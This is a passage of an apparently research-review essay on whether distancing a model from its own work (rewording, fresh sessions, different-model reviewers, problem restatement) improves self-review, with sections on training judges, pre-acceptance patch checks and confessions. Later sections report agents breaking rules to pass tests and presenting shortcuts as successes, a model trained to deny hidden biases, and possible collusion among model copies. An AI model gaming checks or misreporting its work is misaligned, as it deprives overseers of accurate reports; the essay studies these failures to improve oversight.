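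*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how one answer affects the next in 22 open models. Armstrong placed a yes or a no to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" in the model's own turn, then asked a different question about chess. The yes and no versions of the conversation differed by one token, so that token must have caused any change in the second answer. In 21 of the models, it moved the probability that the second answer was yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average.

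Later answers often moved away from the first one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier yes made a later yes more likely for only 19% of question pairs. Sometimes that is reasonable, because a yes to one question can be evidence for a no to another. But in one Qwen model, replacing a prompt about answering a survey with one about being a helpful assistant raised the share from 12% to 81%, although the logic of the questions had not changed. Earlier answers clearly affect later ones, but the results don't show that models stick to their own conclusions, because Armstrong inserted the first answers and never asked a model to reconsider them.

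The evidence for inherited assumptions is more direct. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how an early misreading of a task stays in the context and continues to shape the model's reasoning after the user has supplied the information to correct it. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found examples in real chats. In one, a user asked for code that mapped data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first version, which introduced a bug.

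A second model checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and found problems of this kind in about 14%. To test whether the length of the conversation was responsible, Huang, Choshen and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared when GPT-5.2 answered again, so length alone evidently did not cause them. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, and the model could not carry over a setting that had been removed.

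The earlier assistant turns in the main experiments came from the chat logs, not from the tested models, but the models still carried the mistakes in them forward. This fits poorly with premise 4, that models leave errors uncorrected because the work is their own. It fits better with the view that a model builds on whatever the assistant turn contains.

### What a fresh reviewer loses

The conversation also contains information that a reviewer needs. Suppose the developer said early on that blank lines should not count. A reviewer who sees only the function can't tell that `lines[-n:]` breaks this rule. Or if the developer said that n is always at least 1, a fresh reviewer might report that the function mishandles zero, which will never matter.

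Song's results may show this drawback. The fresh session found 13% of the errors about whether an artefact would work in its intended setting, while the single same-session review found 18%, though Song did not test the difference for significance. When Huang, Choshen and colleagues deleted the whole history from chats, replies became substantially worse. Keeping the user's messages and reducing each assistant reply to one sentence often worked at least as well as keeping everything.

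That suggests giving a fresh reviewer the requirements without the reasoning. Song's subagent, which saw the original request, had something close to this, but it scored lower than the reviewer that saw no request. The difference could be chance, and continuing a chat is a different task from reviewing a document. Nobody has yet shown which parts of a conversation a reviewer should see.

A fresh session also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. *VeriHarness* (2026), which studies checking in long tasks, notes that a second session of the same model can have advantages, such as a narrower job and several competing answers to compare, but that blind spots can persist when no check examines a necessary claim. This is consistent with *Verification Mirage*, where models were lenient towards their own misreadings even in fresh contexts.

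### A different model as reviewer

A second model may have information that the first lacks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model gets 60% of problems right, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

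The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Each checker saw only the problem and an answer, so self-checking here already resembled review in a fresh session. Training for reasoning made models worse at filtering their own answers but better at filtering those of other families. One likely reason is that these models had already checked their answers while writing them. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their first answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 models.

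These averages probably overstate what a developer would gain by switching reviewers. A developer has one solver and chooses among checkers, but Lu and colleagues kept the checker fixed and changed the solver. A strong model's cross-family score therefore includes its work on answers from much weaker models, which contain more mistakes to filter out.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

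*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found the same overlap in newer systems. Among 15 models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them, or 0.40 and 0.38 on harder questions. All 67 models in a larger group, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. Changing the provider therefore removes only a small part of the overlap.

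Errors overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, so part of this correlation is weak evidence of shared flaws in reasoning.

How much the overlap matters depends on how good the reviewer is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate at which both do so is

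*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose the first model accepts 20% of false claims. The correlations below are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families, and the error rates are invented:

| Reviewer | False claims it accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
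|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

The more independent but less accurate reviewer lets more errors through than the model's relative does. The measured effects were also small. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families changed the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' judgments from their activations, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models judged fixed claims, and the overlap could be different when they review each other's work.

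A weaker reviewer also rejects good work. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the models that were more accurate than the grading model were underrated, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever it had made a mistake. A developer who already uses one of the best models therefore benefits from a reviewer from another company mainly if that reviewer is about as capable.

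### Restating the problem

Psychologists have suggested that distance helps people by making them think more abstractly. The nearest counterpart for models is Self-Thought, a method that *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested on puzzles and competition maths. The model answers a problem, then writes a template that lists the variables and constraints and restates the problem in general terms. It then answers again, given the problem, its first answer and the template.

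The comparison methods asked the model to revise directly, to criticise its answer first, to write a checklist or to reflect on its mistakes. The table shows average accuracy over five tasks after one revision:

| Model | First answer | Best of the four other methods | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 72% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 63% | 72% |

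Much of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from word sorting and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. In that game, the published figures imply that it fixed 83% of its wrong answers with Self-Thought and spoiled 5% of its right ones. With Self-Refine, it fixed 18% and spoiled 63%. DeepSeek-R1 also fixed about 80% of its wrong answers with Self-Thought, but it spoiled 13% of its right ones. Because 85% of its answers were right to begin with, its accuracy rose by only one point.

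More attempts alone do not seem to explain the advantage. On the two models for which Wan and colleagues give a detailed comparison, Self-Thought generally matched or beat a majority vote over the same number of answers. A plain summary of the problem also helped less than the template.

This is some evidence that abstraction can help find a specific bug. A template for the developer's function might state that n can be any whole number from zero upwards, which would draw attention to n = 0, the case that `lines[-n:]` gets wrong. But writing down constraints is more exact than taking a broad view of a quarrel, and the template does not make the first answer look like someone else's. The model may just be solving the problem again with a better method.

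The results with borrowed templates support that reading. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 28% to 44% with its own templates and to 62% with templates from GPT-4o-mini, reaching 100% in the Game of 24. Wan and colleagues had chosen the GPT-4o-mini templates from cases where that model went on to correct its answer, so the templates carried outside information about which methods worked.

### The five kinds of distance compared

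Any intervention in the table can be combined with restating the problem. The table lists the most informative result for each intervention, even if that result counts against it.

| Kind of distance | What it changes | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The pronoun or authorship label | Satla and Nagaraj: models corrected 1.43 points fewer wrong answers labelled "yours" than unlabelled ones, in one borderline comparison | Almost none, though new wording can change how severe the model is |
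| Assigned role | The character the model adopts | Hong and colleagues: small models held assigned positions longer as "Andrew", but no model rejected false assumptions significantly longer | Firmer or harsher verdicts that may be no more accurate |
| Turn | The marker in front of the text | Tsui: an average blind spot of 64.5% in 14 non-reasoning models, but a small one in most reasoning models | The conversation misstates who wrote the work |
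| Fresh session | The context | *Cross-Context Review*: F1 of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second same-session review and 27.1% for a single one | Lost requirements and reasons |
| Different model | The reviewer's knowledge and habits | Lu and colleagues: larger gains from checking across families than from self-checking | A second model to run, and more mistakes if it is weaker |

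## What this means for models that supervise themselves

In self-supervised oversight, developers use a model's judgments of its own outputs to help train it, to approve or block its work, and to find out what it did. The model's text appears in a different part of the conversation in each case, which can introduce different biases, so self-distancing that helps in one case can do harm in another.

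### Judgments that train the model

An early example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method Anthropic developed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In its first stage, a model answered a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and revised it. Anthropic then trained a model on the revisions.

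The answer stayed in the assistant's part of the conversation, where the self-correction blind spot could affect the critique. The example request was already in the third person, asking how "the assistant's last response" was harmful. Bai and colleagues still found that even their largest model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, perhaps partly because the request was worded as if there was harm to find. The revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers anyway, and in large models they were about as good without a critique.

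In the second stage, a feedback model read a conversation with two possible responses and chose the less harmful one. Both responses came from the same model, and neither was shown as the feedback model's own turn. Being equally lenient towards both would not have changed its choice, but a preference for particular features in a response could have, and training can amplify such a preference. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

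Recent methods also compare a model's outputs with one another. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about sound produces several lines of reasoning, and a copy with the same weights judges them in pairs. Each line earns one reward for how often it wins and another based on the outcome. The outcome reward matters because the copy may accept the same mistakes the model made while reasoning.

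DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to judge its own mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that when the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding accurate self-assessment. The verifier gives the proof a score *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model predicts that score as *s′*. If the response has the right format, the reward is

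0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)*m*,

where *m* measures how well the written assessment holds up, including whether the flaws it describes exist. Suppose the proof is worthless, so *s* = 0. A model that calls it perfect earns nothing, while a model that explains the real flaws and predicts 0 earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

After training, the model could pick out its better proofs, and it typically identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete. It still assessed each proof in the same response that contained the proof, so training improved its self-assessment without added self-distancing.

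The reward depends on the verifier's accuracy, though. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, a model that spots the flaw and predicts 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that rates the proof perfect can get 1. Training would then teach the model to overlook the same flaws. Human experts scored the first training proofs, but an automated process supplied all the labels in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments.

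### Checks before work is accepted

Developers often check an agent's work by asking it a follow-up question. After the agent writes a patch, for example, they ask in the next message whether it is correct. This puts the patch in an earlier assistant turn, one of the positions where self-attribution bias appeared. Khullar and colleagues note that developers may like this format because it is simple to build and the system can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. Moving the transcript and the action into a new context avoids the bias fairly easily, but the model has to read them again.

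An illustration shows what the leniency could cost. Assume that ratings of good and bad patches follow normal distributions with equal variance, and that the developer sets the threshold so that it flags 5% of good patches. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

*d* = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of bad patches that pass the check is Φ(1.645 − *d*). The table applies this to the AUROCs that Khullar and colleagues measured for a new context, an earlier turn and the same turn. It assumes 1,000 patches, of which 200 are bad:

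| Format | AUROC | Bad patches missed | Number missed | Bad share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 5% | 10 | 1.3% |
| Earlier turn | 0.92 | 37% | 73 | 8.8% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 46% | 93 | 10.9% |

In this example, a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.89 lets through more than nine times as many bad patches as one with an AUROC of 0.99. Real ratings are usually whole numbers and may not follow these curves, and few code reviewers come near 0.99. The figures show how much a modest fall in AUROC can matter, and are not estimates for any product.

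Leniency can let more bad patches through even when it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Suppose the developer sets the threshold using ratings made in a new context, but every rating is half a standard deviation higher when made in the agent's own conversation. The AUROC is still 0.99, but the check now misses 13% of bad patches instead of 5%. The developer could fix this by resetting the threshold if they knew about the shift.

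A developer could easily miss either problem. The obvious way to test a reviewer is to place patches of known quality, often written by people or other models, in the assistant turn. Most of the leniency appears only when a model rates its own work, so this test would give the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured on another model's code. The developer would choose a threshold based on that result and then apply it to the agent's own patches, for which the AUROC in this format is 0.92.

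Patches from weaker models can also make a reviewer look better than it is, because they contain mistakes that are easier to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's mathematical solutions. All three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model. Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also caught its smallest share in Gemini's, so the difficulty of Gemini's errors may be a better explanation than leniency. A realistic test therefore needs new patches written by the model that reviews them, rated in the format the agent will use, and then judged good or bad by software tests or people.

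Self-attribution bias also makes deliberate collusion harder to detect. Some researchers worry that a model with hidden goals might knowingly approve harmful actions by copies of itself. Khullar and colleagues point out that ordinary leniency can have the same result without any intent to collude. A lenient review is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and self-review may be unreliable even when collusion has been ruled out.

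### Reports on the model's own conduct

A developer may also want to know whether an agent broke a rule or took a shortcut. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposed one way to find out. As *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the method trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded honesty in the confession independently of performance on the task. Separating the rewards matters because a model that lost reward for admitting a fault would learn not to admit it. The confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

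A confession follows the model's own answer in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the monitoring methods that imply authorship. Self-attribution bias could therefore make a model describe its conduct too favourably. But moving the confession to a fresh session could remove the information that makes it useful, since an outside reviewer sees only what the model did and wrote.

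Dietz and colleagues showed that this information can matter. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to follow invented biases and to deny doing so. One invented bias was that raters liked answers that mentioned countries' populations. Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights to produce an honest review, and switched them on only after the model had answered.

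| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The zero is unsurprising, because the model was trained to deny the behaviour. The comparison with ordinary Llama is more informative. Ordinary Llama was more distant from the work but did worse as a reviewer, because it had no information about the invented biases and could judge only what was visible in the answers. The trained model's reviews often named the bias responsible.

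Dietz and colleagues also want these reviews in the first person, which is the opposite of self-distancing. Some reviews used phrases like "It appears the model did X", and they suspect that this wording makes the model more likely to rely on the visible text than on the information it has about its own behaviour. They did not test this. Rewording the request changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in one version of the method, and by up to nine in another.

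An agent can recognise a problem and still leave it out of its report. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models programming tasks in which one automatic test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking a rule. Two Claude models never broke a rule, and they reported the contradiction in 238 of 240 attempts. The other five models broke a rule in 467 attempts. Two models acting as judges found that the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of these attempts, but explained it clearly in the final report in only 30%.

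The five models differed greatly. Kimi K3 explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 rule-breaking attempts, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a similar problem. In 42.7% of the runs where the agent took an improper shortcut, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a success. More distance would not obviously help, because the agents had already noticed what they failed to report.

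These agents wrote ordinary final reports, and a direct question might have led them to disclose more. Clearer instructions helped earlier in the process. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over the test and that they could report a conflict, none broke the rule in 280 attempts.

Whether a model admits failure can also depend on chance differences in training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Across the runs, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. Even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change how often the model admitted failure.

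In the same experiments, Feng and colleagues taught the model to use a neutral phrase without specifying when, and the phrase's frequency varied from 0% to 90% between training runs. When they tied the phrase to an explicit cue, 19 of 20 final models followed the rule perfectly. This is an argument for rewarding honest reports directly, as the work on confessions does, instead of hoping that training for something else will preserve honesty.

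Developers also have reason to repeat tests whenever a model changes. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same kind of impossible programming task to 44 model versions. Differences between versions explained 44% of the variation in rule-breaking, compared with 5% for the task and the pressure on the agent combined. In several model families, a new version broke the rules far less than the one before it, so results from an old version may be a poor guide to how its replacement behaves.

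### Self-critical language

A model prompted to be an honest outside critic may produce text that sounds like one, but a small study from October 2026 suggests that sounding like one is weak evidence of good judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee chose answers that ran against expectations. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was about hockey tickets.

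After most of the sessions, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices. Lee then counted how many explanations contained a form of the word "stereotype". The accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions in which the models received no information about where the answers came from:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
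| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

On a task where guessing would give 33% accuracy, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model, the most confident and the most self-critical. Having more mistakes to criticise does not explain this pattern, because GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and as confident but almost never mentioned stereotypes. The amount of self-criticism is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is accurate or inaccurate.

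The study shows that a model can fluently explain a bias it did not avoid, so a developer comparing two review prompts should count the real faults each one finds and the false alarms it raises, and ignore how humble the reviews sound. The study does not show that self-criticism makes judgment worse, or that DeepSeek V4 would have repeated its mistakes after explaining them. It has only three texts on one topic, and a count of one word can't distinguish self-criticism from the word's other uses. The models also wrote their explanations after learning the answers, and Lee did not give them another attempt in the same session.

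### Leniency and ignorance

The main objection to relying on distance is that it can make a model less lenient toward its own output but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A critic in a fresh session has the same weights, so a model that doesn't know how Python treats −0 will still miss the fault in `lines[-n:]`. A different model may know, although models also share many errors.

How much this matters depends on how often models can recognise mistakes that they nevertheless make. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and describe a flaw. To compare these abilities, they measured the average quality of a single answer, then of whichever of two answers the model judged better. Finally, they measured the quality of the answer chosen from two by comparing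 how serious a valid flaw the model could point out in each.

Picking the answer the model judged best improved on a single answer unless the model could not do the task at all, so the models had some knowledge they had not used when answering. Judgment worked better than written critiques on summaries and a logic task, which suggests that the models could sometimes tell that an answer was poor without explaining why. Critiques worked better on addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between judging and critiquing was smaller in larger models.

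A model may judge an output correctly without knowing about its flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might instead recognise the style of a person who tends to write poor summaries. Classifiers trained on a model's internal states raise a similar problem. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one such classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessment. But according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible text can do as well as such classifiers in the usual kind of test, so the classifier's higher score may not reflect hidden knowledge.

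On ordinary questions, a model's internal states may add little to what another model could work out. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared classifiers that predicted whether a model's answer was correct from either that model's internal states or another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, using the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, and in mathematics it gave none. A fresh session is therefore probably at less of a disadvantage when judging whether a patch works than when judging whether the agent broke a rule.

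In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) offer a clearer way to tell unused knowledge from ignorance. They taught small models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one before they could name the right one. With too little training they could neither judge a cure nor name the right one, and with enough they could usually do both.

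The same stages appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they answered questions about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from different years. A review can help with a fact that a model recognises but cannot recall, but not with an old lottery number that it neither recalls nor recognises.

Davidson and colleagues also found errors that checking would not fix. When they changed a fact and continued training, the models switched to giving the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. A model in this state could approve an outdated answer without being biased toward it, so a neutral question would not prevent the error.

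Simple changes can still be worthwhile when a model has knowledge it isn't using. In Khullar and colleagues' coding task, the model lost accuracy in its own conversation, but a new context recovered it without training or a second model, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the loss. In the illustration, using a new context stopped 83 of the 93 bad patches from getting through.

A developer can test how many faults an agent misses because of the setting, and how many it misses anyway, by having it review the same work in different settings. Suppose an agent's patches contain 100 faults that thorough testing has exposed. The agent finds 40 when it reviews them in the original conversation, and the same 40 plus another 20 in a fresh session, without raising more false alarms. The fresh session is worth using because it finds those extra 20. Finding the remaining 40 would require running the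 tests, a reviewer that knows something the agent does not, or a better way of searching for faults.
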